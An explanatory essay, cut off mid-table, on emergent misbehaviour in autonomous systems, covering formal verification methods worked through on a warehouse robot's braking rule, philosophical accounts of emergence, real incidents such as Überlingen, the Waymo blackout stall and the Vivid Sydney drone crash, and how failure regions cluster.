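# Emergent behaviour in autonomous systems: why its triggers are hard to predict, and what formal methods can do about it

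## Autonomous systems, safety requirements and formal methods

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal and chooses how to reach it with little human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, unmanned aircraft and planetary rovers. Many of these systems share roads, corridors or airspace with people, so engineers want good evidence that they will behave safely before deploying them. That evidence is hard to get, partly because the systems sometimes do things nobody designed them to do. One source of evidence is formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for writing down exactly what a system must do and proving that a description of the system does it. Computer scientists developed most of these techniques for ordinary programs and computer chips. Applying them to machines that choose their own actions in the open world is newer and much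 harder.

### Autonomy and automation

There is no generally accepted definition of autonomy. According to Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a working group of the IEEE, the international engineering society, agreed that an autonomous system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings.

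The main difference between autonomy and automation is the condition about surroundings. A robot in an assembly plant may work without human help, and may even be clever, but Leahy and colleagues class it as automated because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. On this view, autonomy depends on the setting as well as the software, so even a fairly unintelligent machine can be autonomous. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, makes a similar distinction, in which automated systems apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data, while autonomous ones have to make sense of an unstructured world and decide under uncertainty.

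NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) notes that autonomy often relies on automation as a building block. For example, a delivery robot that finds its own way round a busy warehouse is autonomous because of its route planner, but the braking rule beneath the planner is plain automation. The robot cruises at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Every half second, a sensor measures the distance to whatever is ahead. If the reading is 2.5 metres or less, the robot brakes to a halt; otherwise it carries on. The designer chose 2.5 metres by adding a half-metre margin to the stopping distance.

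### From "no collision" to a specification

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls a system safety-critical if its failure may lead to serious injury or death, or to ecological or financial disaster. Luckcuck suggests focusing formal methods on the most critical parts of a system. In the warehouse robot, the braking rule is safety-critical, but the battery display probably isn't.

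A requirement is a statement of what the system must or must not do, in this example "no collision". A specification is the same requirement written precisely enough to check. If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, the specification is that *d* is always above zero. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, the most common version, this specification is G(*d* > 0), where G means "always".

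Few engineers enjoy writing formulas, so tools such as NASA's FRET generate them from requirements written in a restricted form of English. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot that must keep a safe distance from obstacles. Its developers entered that requirement in FRET, which translated it into temporal logic. For the warehouse robot, the English would be something like "the robot shall always satisfy distance > 0".

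Even this short translation reveals a gap, because a robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies G(*d* > 0). The designer also needs to specify that the robot eventually reaches its destination, and may need other specifications that nobody has thought of yet.

Real requirements are usually messier. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. One car driving day and night would take about 114 years to log a million hours, and collecting the statistics would mean putting an unverified system on the road. So engineers break the target down into reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system that together would achieve it. Leahy and colleagues also give the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", which needs separate specifications for how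 the system perceives a pedestrian, what it decides and how it carries out the decision. Engineers describe these three things in quite different terms, and connecting the descriptions is difficult.

### Verification, testing and simulation

Verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking whether those requirements were the right ones. Luckcuck borrows the software engineer Barry Boehm's wording, which frames verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

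The most direct way to verify an autonomous system is to test it. Physical tests of a robot take time to set up and can endanger the testers early in development. Simulation replaces the world, and sometimes the robot, with a program, so engineers can run far more cases and crashes do no harm. A simulator need not be very realistic to be useful. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of a robot that showed 33 bugs in a field test, all but one of which also appeared in a low-fidelity simulation.

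Testing and simulation examine one run at a time, whereas formal verification aims to cover every possible run. To do this, it normally needs a model, which is a simplified mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The warehouse robot's model contains two quantities, distance and speed, and the rules by which they change. It assumes a straight path with a fixed wall at the end, a sensor that is always right, and brakes that always slow the robot at exactly 1 metre per second squared.

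Whether those assumptions are reasonable depends on where the robot will work. The car industry calls the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function its operational design domain. The standard definition comes from SAE, the automotive engineers' society, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats it in the British vocabulary for automated vehicles. The definition covers weather and other environmental conditions, geography, time of day, and whether particular kinds of traffic or road are present. A warehouse robot's domain might be "indoors, level floor, dry". Leahy and colleagues would like the idea extended beyond cars in this way, though they point out that homes are less structured than roads.

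The term now matters to regulators too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, notes its emphasis on defining the operational design domain. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. It does not list formal proof among these methods. Part of the package, a related regulation on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) circulated it as a draft after receiving it on 28 July, with a six-month period before it counts as adopted.

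### Four ways to check the braking rule

Model checking explores every state of a model. A state gives the value of every variable in the model, here distance and speed. In its basic form the method needs a finite number of states, so in this model distance changes in steps of 12.5 centimetres up to 10 metres, and time jumps from one sensor reading to the next. That gives 81 distances and five speeds (2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 metres per second), or at most 405 states. The robot may start at full speed from any of the 41 distances between 5 and 10 metres. The model checker follows the rule from each starting distance and reports any run in which the distance reaches zero.

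It finds 21 bad starts out of 41. In one of them, the robot starts 5.625 metres from the wall and takes readings of 4.625, 3.625 and 2.625 metres. The last is just above the threshold, so the robot carries on. Half a second later the reading is 1.625 metres and the robot brakes, but it needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall at almost 0.9 metres per second. A concrete run that violates the specification, like this one, is called a counterexample. The designer can use it to find the fault, which is that the half-metre margin is smaller than the metre the robot travels between readings. If the robot starts 5.5 metres away, 12.5 centimetres closer, it stops half a metre from the wall.

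If the designer raises the threshold to 3 metres, the same search finds no violation from any start. Larger models are harder to search because the number of states multiplies with every addition. Two such robots have up to 164,025 joint states. Specialists call this state space explosion, and much of the skill lies in choosing a model small enough to search. Even so, people have model-checked substantial systems. Luckcuck describes how Webster and colleagues model-checked the decision-making program of a pilotless aircraft against the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air.

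Theorem proving replaces the enumeration with an argument. Let *c* be the cruising speed, *b* the braking strength, *T* the time between readings and *D* the threshold. The claim is that the robot never hits the wall provided

*D* ≥ *cT* + *c*²/2*b*.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break. Here the invariant is that the robot always has more room than it needs to stop, or *d* > *v*²/2*b*, where *v* is its current speed. The proof has two cases.

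- While cruising, the robot carries on only if the reading was above *D*. Before the next reading it covers at most *cT*, which leaves more than *c*²/2*b*.
- While braking for *s* seconds, the robot covers *vs* − *bs*²/2. Its stopping distance shrinks from *v*²/2*b* to (*v* − *bs*)²/2*b*, which is a reduction of exactly the same amount. The room left over stays constant.

So the invariant holds throughout, and since *v*²/2*b* is never negative, *d* stays above zero. With the warehouse robot's numbers, the condition gives *D* ≥ 1 + 2 = 3 metres. The argument uses no grid and holds for infinitely many combinations of speed, braking strength and distance. In practice, a person often supplies the invariant, and a program called a theorem prover fills in and checks the steps. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that a ground rover keeps clear of stationary and moving obstacles,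 and Luckcuck notes that the prover carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

Constraint solving looks for a violation. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a list of constraints on numbers and other data, and tries either to find values that meet all of them or to establish that no such values exist. For the original rule, the constraints on a reading *r* are *r* > 2.5, so that the robot carries on, and *r* − 1 ≤ 2, so that it has no room to spare half a second later. The solver might return *r* = 2.75. Changing 2.5 to 3 makes the constraints contradict each other, so the solver reports that they have no solution, which amounts to a proof of the cruising case above. SMT solvers often do this kind of work inside other tools. In another of Luckcuck's examples, researchers verified three safety properties of the grasping algorithm for a satellite's robotic arm, meant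 for collecting orbital debris. They wrote the model in Dafny, a program verifier that used the SMT solver Z3 for the checks.

Reachability analysis computes every state the system can get into. VALU3S's *Reachability-analysis-based verification for safety-critical hybrid systems* presents it as an exhaustive alternative to large batches of random simulations. (A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with discrete switches, as the braking robot does.) The analysis starts with a range of initial conditions and computes how the whole set moves over a finite time. It suits quantities that engineers know only roughly. Suppose the warehouse floor is sometimes damp, so that braking strength lies anywhere between 0.8 and 1 metre per second squared and stopping takes between 2 and 2.5 metres. With the threshold at 3 metres, the robot starts to brake between 2 and 3 metres from the wall. The computed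 stopping points then run from 1 metre short of the wall to half a metre past it, so the 3-metre rule is no longer safe. A threshold of 3.5 metres only just keeps the whole set on the near side of the wall.

### What a proof covers

For most systems with continuous motion, a tool cannot compute the reachable set exactly, so it computes a slightly larger set that contains it. If the larger set stays clear of the wall, the true set does too. This method occasionally produces false alarms. For example, a tool that extends the set outwards by 5 centimetres would reject the 3.5-metre threshold, although no run of the model touches the wall.

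A verification method is sound if every model it passes meets the specification in all cases. A sound method may reject a safe design or fail to reach an answer, but it never passes an unsafe design. Testing does not provide this guarantee. Someone who tested the original rule from only the 20 good starting distances would have seen it work every time.

A sound proof shows only that a model meets its specification. The proof of the 3-metre rule is correct, but the robot can still hit the wall on a damp floor because the model describes braking on a dry one. The proof also doesn't cover a glass door that the sensor fails to detect, or a person who steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models and the world. Engineers can narrow it with a better model, a tighter operational design domain, or a runtime monitor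 that checks some of the assumptions while the robot is moving.

Formal verification is also limited to the properties stated in the specification. If the specification requires only that a robot stop a safe distance from the wall, a robot that does so but blocks the fire exit still meets it.

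## What makes behaviour emergent

The warehouse robot with the 2.5-metre threshold hits the wall even though its sensor, brakes and program all work as designed. Engineers often call behaviour like this emergent. Other people use the word for flocks of birds, the liquidity of water and the human mind, and philosophers have argued for about a century over what these things have in common. The argument has some practical importance because the proposed definitions differ on whether any model could have prevented the surprise.

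### Resultant, weak and strong

In the loosest definition, which Fromm gives in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, a property is emergent if the whole system has it and none of its basic elements does. The slope of a sand pile is emergent in this sense, because no single grain has a slope. Philosophers call this nominal emergence, and it is extremely common. Fromm's examples include the ordinary function of a clock or a computer program, so the label doesn't help a safety engineer decide what to worry about.

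In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby calls large-scale properties "resultant" when they follow straightforwardly from small-scale ones. The robot's crash is resultant once someone calculates the minimum threshold, because they can then see that 2.5 metres is too small without running or simulating the robot.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead. After 150 steps, a pattern of five live cells called the R pentomino has produced several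 stable blocks, two small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, and some clusters that are still changing. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find out whether the R pentomino grows for ever was to let it run.

According to Bedau, whether behaviour is emergent depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on human limitations. Without one, even a calculator vastly faster than any person would have to go through the steps.

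This definition is too broad, because a meaningless jumble of cells at step 150 also meets it. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain therefore also requires the large-scale state to be compressible, meaning that some description shorter than a cell-by-cell list must capture it. "The junction is blocked" would qualify, since it replaces a long list of vehicle positions.

Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. Bedau takes his version from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, who requires that the property depend on the parts, belong to none of them individually, be more than a matter of how they fit together, and directly influence what they do. This influence of the whole on its parts is called downward causation. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers instead calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from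 truths about the lower level.

Bedau finds O'Connor's version "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers, most of which were about 25 years old when he wrote. Engineering gives no obvious reason to believe in it either, since investigators can usually trace a failure to parts and their interactions afterwards. Rushby uses the phrase "downward causation" in a weaker sense. When a flock flows around an obstacle, each bird responds to its neighbours, so it both affects the flock and is affected by the flock's shape.

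Finally, people often call something emergent simply because it surprised them. Chalmers defines weak emergence similarly, applying it to phenomena that are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. This makes "weak emergence" an awkward term, because Bedau's definition of it depends on which derivations exist, not on what anyone expected.

### A fact about the system, or about its designers?

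Rushby doubts that the philosophical notions add much. He suspects that emergence, as applied to system failures, is "more glitter than substance", and that weakly emergent behaviour is just behaviour that current theories do not explain. On this view, a quality stops being emergent and becomes resultant once someone learns to explain it. For example, a model in which cars can always overtake leaves traffic jams unexplained. If the model adds the rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot pass a slower one and has to brake, it produces jams.

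This doesn't mean people should always work from the bottom up. Rushby points out that chemists had good theories long before quantum mechanics explained them, and that people still use Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, although physicists can derive it from the statistics of molecules.

Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, argues for the other side. One of his examples is Langton's ant, an imaginary ant that walks on a grid of black and white squares, turning right on black and left on white and changing the colour of each square as it leaves. For about 10,000 steps the ant appears to wander at random. Then it starts repeating a pattern of 104 steps that carries it off in a straight line. The rules are simple and involve no chance, yet nobody has found a way to predict the straight line except by following the ant. Zwirn calls a process computationally irreducible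 if one cannot reach its *n*th step without passing through all the earlier ones, or close approximations to them. Irreducibility in this sense is a property of the process and does not depend on the observer.

He concedes that part of what people call emergence is just surprise, which a being that could run thousands of steps in its head wouldn't feel. A more serious weakness, which he also concedes, is that mathematicians have not yet proved that any function meets his formal definition of irreducibility, so the ant is only a candidate. Someone may still find a shortcut, and Rushby could then say that the ant's apparent emergence had been a matter of ignorance.

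In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) ran 3,030 randomly filled Game of Life grids for 5,000 steps each, with starting densities from 0% to 100% of cells alive. The great majority of grids that started between about 7% and 70% ended up with around 2.9% of their cells alive. Models built from the rules alone failed to predict this figure, though curves fitted to the results afterwards can easily reproduce it. Schmickl concludes that the figure may be strongly emergent, and that it may be impossible in principle to tell weak and strong emergence apart. I don't think the second conclusion follows from Bedau's definitions, since weak emergence requires only that simulation produce the figure, and it does.

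 His experiment shows that some plausible shortcuts fail, which leaves open whether a better one exists.

The dispute affects how engineers spend their limited time. If surprises come only from weak models, it makes sense to keep improving the models and searching them for hazards. If some behaviour has no description simpler than the system itself, part of that effort is wasted, and the time is better spent simulating the whole system and watching it in use. Engineers can rarely tell which situation they are in, so they need to do both.

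Even if Zwirn is right, we may still be able to prove some properties of a system whose detailed behaviour is irreducible. In the Game of Life, a cell can come alive only next to live cells, so no pattern spreads by more than one cell per step. A cell 200 squares away from the R pentomino must therefore still be dead after 150 steps. This argument resembles a safety proof because it rules out an event while predicting almost nothing else about the pattern.

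A modest definition in the spirit of Rushby suits safety work best: emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that its designers did not derive from their descriptions of its parts. The robot's crash was emergent for the designer who chose 2.5 metres, but stopped being emergent once model checking revealed it. This definition covers both deeply unpredictable behaviour and behaviour the designers could have predicted with more analysis. Some philosophers would object to grouping the two, but both are equally dangerous to a person standing in front of the robot.

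### How a verified system can still misbehave

Rushby calls emergent behaviour that is harmful or unwanted "emergent misbehaviour". In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Jeffrey Mogul expects it to increase as software becomes more complex, interconnected and widely distributed. Rushby notes that Mogul's examples mostly concern operating systems and networks that become slow or unfair, with fewer cases of outright failure. In one of Mogul's examples, routers send each other periodic messages on separate timers, which can gradually synchronise so that all the messages go out at once. This synchronisation is a property of the network and has no meaning for a single router.

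Rushby then gives two explanations for how a system can fail after engineers have verified both its components and the design that combines them.

The first source of emergent behaviour is a requirement that nobody anticipated. The engineers proved properties *P*, *Q* and *R*, but the system also needed a property *S*. Suppose a warehouse runs 20 robots, and its engineers have proved that each one returns to its charger before its battery runs out. The robots start their shift together, so they all return at about the same time. Their chargers draw 5 amps each, or 100 in total, but the circuit can carry only 80, so the power goes off. Here *S* is "the chargers never draw more than 80 amps between them", and anyone who had written it down could have found the problem by multiplying 20 by 5.

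Rushby suggests that competent engineers may miss *S* because it belongs to a different vocabulary from the one they used for the components. A robot's specification, for example, covers batteries and routes but not the building's wiring. He cites a similar observation by Black and Koopman that "collision" may appear in the safety goal of a whole car but has no meaning at the level of the brakes, the steering or the accelerator.

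His second answer is an unanticipated interaction. Write *A* ∥ *B* for components *A* and *B* running together, and ⊢ for "guarantees". The engineers have shown that

*A* ∥ *B* ⊢ *P* and *A* ∥ *C* ⊢ *Q*,

but when they put all three together,

*A* ∥ *B* ∥ *C* ⊬ *P*.

Imagine a car travelling at 20 metres per second with these three components:

- *A* is the brake controller. It slows the car for junctions, at up to 6 metres per second squared, unless it receives a message naming another strength. It always follows the latest message.
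- *B* is the obstacle detector. It measures the distance ahead ten times a second, and when a stationary obstacle is 30 metres away or less it sends one message calling for braking at 8 metres per second squared.
- *C* is the rear guard. If the car is braking harder than 4 metres per second squared and another vehicle is less than 15 metres behind, it sends a message calling for 4.

Let *P* be "the car stops before it reaches the obstacle". With only *A* and *B*, the car travels at most 2 metres between readings, so it has at least 28 metres left when it starts to brake. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so *P* holds with at least 3 metres to spare. Let *Q* be "when a vehicle is close behind, hard braking lasts no more than an instant". With only *A* and *C*, the rear guard's message arrives almost as soon as hard braking begins, so *Q* holds too.

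When the three run together with an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind, *B* sends its message and the car brakes at 8 m/s². *C* detects hard braking with a lorry behind and sends a message calling for 4 m/s². *A* follows the latest message, so the car now needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. It has 30 at most and hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second, even though every component has done what its specification requires.

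The proof about *A* and *B* had an unwritten premise, that nothing else sends messages to *A*, and adding *C* makes that premise false. This is why *P* can fail even though adding a premise to a valid argument can't make its conclusion false. Rushby therefore also calls unanticipated interactions "overlooked assumptions". Giving *B*'s messages priority would restore *P* but violate *Q*. The two requirements conflict whenever there is an obstacle ahead and a lorry behind, and nobody who analysed the components in pairs had to choose between them. According to Rushby, this kind of problem is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

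Interactions like this also happen in real networks. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a network arranged as a tree, in which a broadcast message travels up to the root and then back down every branch. When someone disconnects a cable, the next broadcast reflects off the open end and comes back looking like a new message. The nearest machine forwards it to the root, which sends it down again, and the cycle repeats as fast as the network can carry it. Reflection involves electrical signals and broadcasting involves routing, so an engineer could understand either one thoroughly without thinking about the other. Components can also interact without exchanging messages. Rushby mentions Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, which had no data connection but could still affect each other physically.

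Rushby attributes all emergent misbehaviour to ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Engineers may not know all the requirements they will turn out to care about, everything a component can do, or all the ways components can affect each other. The warehouse chargers are an example of unknown requirements, and the car is an example of unknown interactions.

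The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful example of not knowing what a component can do. *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties*, by the safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2022), proposed it for a guidance document. In its hazard analysis, Boeing considered that a fault in MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim software, might push the trim steadily out of position. Boeing assumed that the pilots could then cut the power to the trim and wind it back by hand. Winding it back by hand is almost impossible when the forces on the pitch controls are strong. Ladkin adds that people in aviation had known about this since the 1960s and that later designers seem to have overlooked it. The ignorance that matters is therefore that of the people doing the analysis, who may not know something that is already on record.

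### Faults, bugs, chance and new inputs

A practical test for emergence is whether the behaviour would still occur if every part met its own specification. Not every unexpected failure passes this test. Fromm uses the term more broadly and counts unforeseeable software failures in general as an undesirable form of emergence, which would include even an unnoticed typing error.

If the warehouse robot's sensor sticks at 10 metres, the robot hits the wall because of a component fault, which an engineer could find by testing the sensor alone. If the programmer types 2 metres where the design has 3, the crash comes from a coding bug, which comparing the program with the design would reveal. Fixing the sensor or the code prevents the crash. However, a fault in one component can also set off an interaction among healthy ones, as the disconnected cable did, so the boundary is not always clear. Rushby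 explicitly includes failures of *C* among the events that can upset *A* and *B*.

Randomness is also distinct from emergence. An engineer who knows that a brake fails once in a million hours can derive that some robots will crash, though not which ones. The Game of Life is hard to predict even though it contains no chance.

A shift in the input data is harder to classify. Suppose a robot learned to recognise obstacles from pictures of cardboard boxes and fails to recognise a pallet wrapped in shiny plastic. A single component can fail like this without interacting with others, so it isn't a clear case of emergence. But nobody can completely specify what a learned component should recognise, so it is hard to say whether the component broke its specification or the designers misjudged what it could do. If the mistake then spreads through components that behave correctly, both descriptions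 may apply.

Language-model researchers use "emergent abilities" in yet another sense, for skills that larger models show and smaller ones lack. Emergent misbehaviour, in Rushby's sense, concerns a single system and the parts its designers described. A new ability could contribute to such misbehaviour if the designers had assumed the model lacked it, but the two ideas are otherwise unrelated.

### Phantom traffic jams

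A phantom jam is a traffic jam with no accident, roadworks or bottleneck to explain it. One driver slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and has to slow a little more, and the same happens with each driver after that. Suppose the first car drops from 20 to 18 metres per second, and each driver's drop is 10% larger than that of the driver ahead. The 25th car behind the first then stops completely. By that time, the first driver may be back at full speed and unaware of having caused a jam.

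Every car in the queue may meet its own requirements. If controllers replaced the drivers, engineers could in principle prove that no car ever hits the one ahead, and the queue could still stop. The missing property is something like "small disturbances die out", an *S* that only makes sense for a line of cars. The jam is emergent for a designer who considered one car at a time but resultant for a traffic engineer, because, as Rushby notes, more sophisticated models of traffic predict these waves.

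### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Rushby lists the collision among his examples of emergent misbehaviour. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see these directions, told the airliner's crew to descend. Moments later TCAS directed them to climb. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed TCAS's direction to descend, so both aircraft descended.

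This closely resembles the car with three components. Two crews avoid each other if both follow TCAS or both follow a competent controller, but not necessarily if one follows TCAS and the other follows the controller. This interaction was not the only problem, though. The controller was covering two workstations alone, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance. The interaction was also partly known, because two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict between TCAS and a controller. By 2002, failing to act on a known interaction was as much the problem as failing to foresee one.

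### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the lights were out, with some taxis stopping in the middle, and blocked streets until the company suspended its service.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up and cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution in its early days, and says it had worked well in smaller outages.

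This can happen quite suddenly. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute from cars, or 20 in total. If 18 requests arrive each minute, cars get a reply fairly quickly. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, even though nothing about any individual car has changed. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait another five minutes.

The timeline in a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026) is consistent with this account. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, and at about 5.55 pm the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. That figure includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it overstates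 the problem at the lights. Waymo had earlier refused to give the number at a public meeting, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

The overload also made the problem harder to resolve. According to a summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the head of the city's emergency department, who said her dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes.

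Whether this was emergent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. A car that waits for confirmation at a confusing junction is doing what its designers intended. The blockage belongs to the larger system of cars, remote workers and dark signals, in which cars that otherwise operate separately all depend on the same group of people. On that wider view it is a good example of an unanticipated interaction, although someone could have done the simple queueing arithmetic beforehand. ABC7 News reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that Waymo can now notify the whole fleet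 of a regional outage, so that cars need not request confirmation at each dark signal.

### The Vivid Sydney drone show

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a light show over Sydney's Darling Harbour. Most fell into the water, but six landed on boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*). ScienceAlert reported that nobody was hurt.

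The operator's account of the drone crashes at Vivid Sydney suggests what engineers call a common-cause failure rather than emergent behaviour. In City Hub's *Vivid Sydney Drone Shows Halted After Dozens Crash Into Harbour*, the organisers blame an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment". The operator, SkyMagic, says that interference made some drones' positions inaccurate and that those drones then carried out their automatic emergency landings. If so, 89 drones responded separately to the same outside disturbance, each as its designers had planned.

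In a trade report in *Earth-Bound*, Nelson (2026) instead describes a technical fault that caused a "cascading failure". A real cascade, in which one drone's response disturbed the next, would be a much better candidate for emergence, but the published accounts describe no such mechanism. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau has opened an investigation, which would be most useful if it established whether a drone flying alone in the same radio conditions would also have come down.

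## Trigger regions: their size, shape and rarity

The warehouse robot with the 2.5-metre threshold crashes from only some starting distances. The inputs that cause an unanticipated behaviour like this crash make up its trigger region, which software testers usually call a failure region.

The robot's region is simple enough to work out by hand. The robot travels one metre between readings, so the first reading at or below the threshold lies between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. If that reading is above 2 metres the robot stops in time, and otherwise it reaches the wall. Counting back in whole metres, the bad starts between 5 and 10 metres form five bands, from 5.5 to 6 metres, from 6.5 to 7 metres and so on. (A start at exactly 5 metres is also bad.)

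### Failure rate and failure pattern

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines the failure rate as the proportion of all possible inputs that cause failure. The five bands cover 2.5 of the 5 metres, so the robot's failure rate is one half.

This figure is based on every starting position being equally likely, which is rarely true in practice. If the robot always starts from a dock 5.25 metres from the wall, it never crashes, but if someone moves the dock to 5.75 metres, it crashes every time. The share of possible inputs that fail is one half in both cases, but the probability of failure in use, which is what matters to people near the robot, goes from 0 to 1.

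The failure pattern is the shape and location of the failure region. Huang, Sun and colleagues explain in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) that testers usually distinguish block, strip and point patterns. A block pattern consists of one or a few compact regions. A strip is narrow and elongated, according to *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019). Programmers can easily create a strip by putting a boundary in slightly the wrong place. If a program checks whether *x* + *y* is above 10 instead of above 11, it fails on a thin diagonal strip of inputs.

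The robot's bands also become strips if its cruising speed varies. On a chart of starting distance against speed, the strips slant because a faster robot covers more ground between readings. They narrow as the speed falls and vanish at about 1.8 metres per second, where a 2.5-metre threshold is enough.

In a point pattern, the failing inputs are isolated or form tiny regions scattered over the whole range. An ordering system that fails whenever the order number is a multiple of 4,096 would have this pattern.

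### The evidence for clustering

Several research groups have independently found that failing inputs tend to cluster, so the neighbours of a failing input usually fail too. Huang and colleagues add that the researchers who named the three patterns thought blocks and strips were more common than points. If this is right, a tester whose last test passed should try a quite different input next.

The evidence for clustering comes mainly from numerical programs. Ammann and Knight examined faulty programs for missile-launch decisions and found that the failure regions were locally continuous, at least at the resolution of their scan. Bishop studied faulty programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, and every failure he detected lay in a contiguous region. Such programs mostly compare numbers and do arithmetic, so similar inputs usually follow the same path through the code. There is less reason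 to expect clustering in a program that looks up names in a table.

Simulations can't fill this gap. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* describes a typical simulation, in which researchers represent the possible inputs as a cube, choose a failure rate and a pattern, and place the failure region at random inside the cube. This shows how well a testing method works if failures cluster, but it can't show whether they do, because the researchers chose the pattern themselves.

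Huang and colleagues use clustering to map a region once a tester has found one failure. Their program steps away from the failing input in one direction until a test passes, then turns back with a step half as long to close in on the edge. Repeating this in several directions outlines the region. To keep the problem simple, they assume a single convex region, though they say that faulty programs commonly have several. On the warehouse robot, a search from 5.75 metres with small steps would outline the band between 5.5 and 6 metres but would not reveal the other four.

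### Sequences and images

An autonomous system often responds to a history of sensor readings rather than a single one. In the model-checking example, the robot's distance had 81 possible values, so ten readings in a row could form 81¹⁰ histories, or about 12 billion billion, although the laws of motion rule out most of them.

It is also unclear which histories count as neighbours. Suppose a sensor gives the same false reading in two runs, but half a second later in the second run. An engineer would call these histories almost identical, but a reading-by-reading comparison shows two large differences. If a failure depends on the gap between two false readings, the trigger region looks scattered on a chart of the readings but compact on a chart of the gap.

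Images raise the same problem on a much larger scale. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers. With 256 shades for each pixel, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible pictures, nearly all of which look like static. The share of them that a robot misreads is therefore almost no guide to its safety, and only the probability of a misreading in use is worth estimating. Volume is also misleading, because a block that covers 90% of the range of every pixel contains only a fraction of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ of the possible pictures.

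The robot that fails to recognise a pallet wrapped in shiny plastic will probably still fail if the pallet moves slightly to the left, but this movement can change thousands of pixel values. Engineers can make the region compact again by describing the scene with a few quantities, such as the pallet's position, the lighting and the shininess of the wrapping. This only works if they include the quantity that matters. If they leave out shininess, the robot seems to fail on a few random pallets.

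With learned components, a successful test is also weaker evidence that similar inputs will be handled correctly. Pixel changes too small to see can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture. We can't tell from the studies of missile and reactor programs how failures like these are arranged among the possible inputs.

### How extra conditions make a failure rare

Suppose a failure occurs exactly when each of *d* inputs lies in a band covering 1% of its range. If a tester chooses every input uniformly and independently at random, the failure rate is 0.01 to the power *d*, and the first failure takes an average of 100 to the power *d* tests to find.

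| Inputs that must be in their bands | Failure rate | Average number of random tests | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
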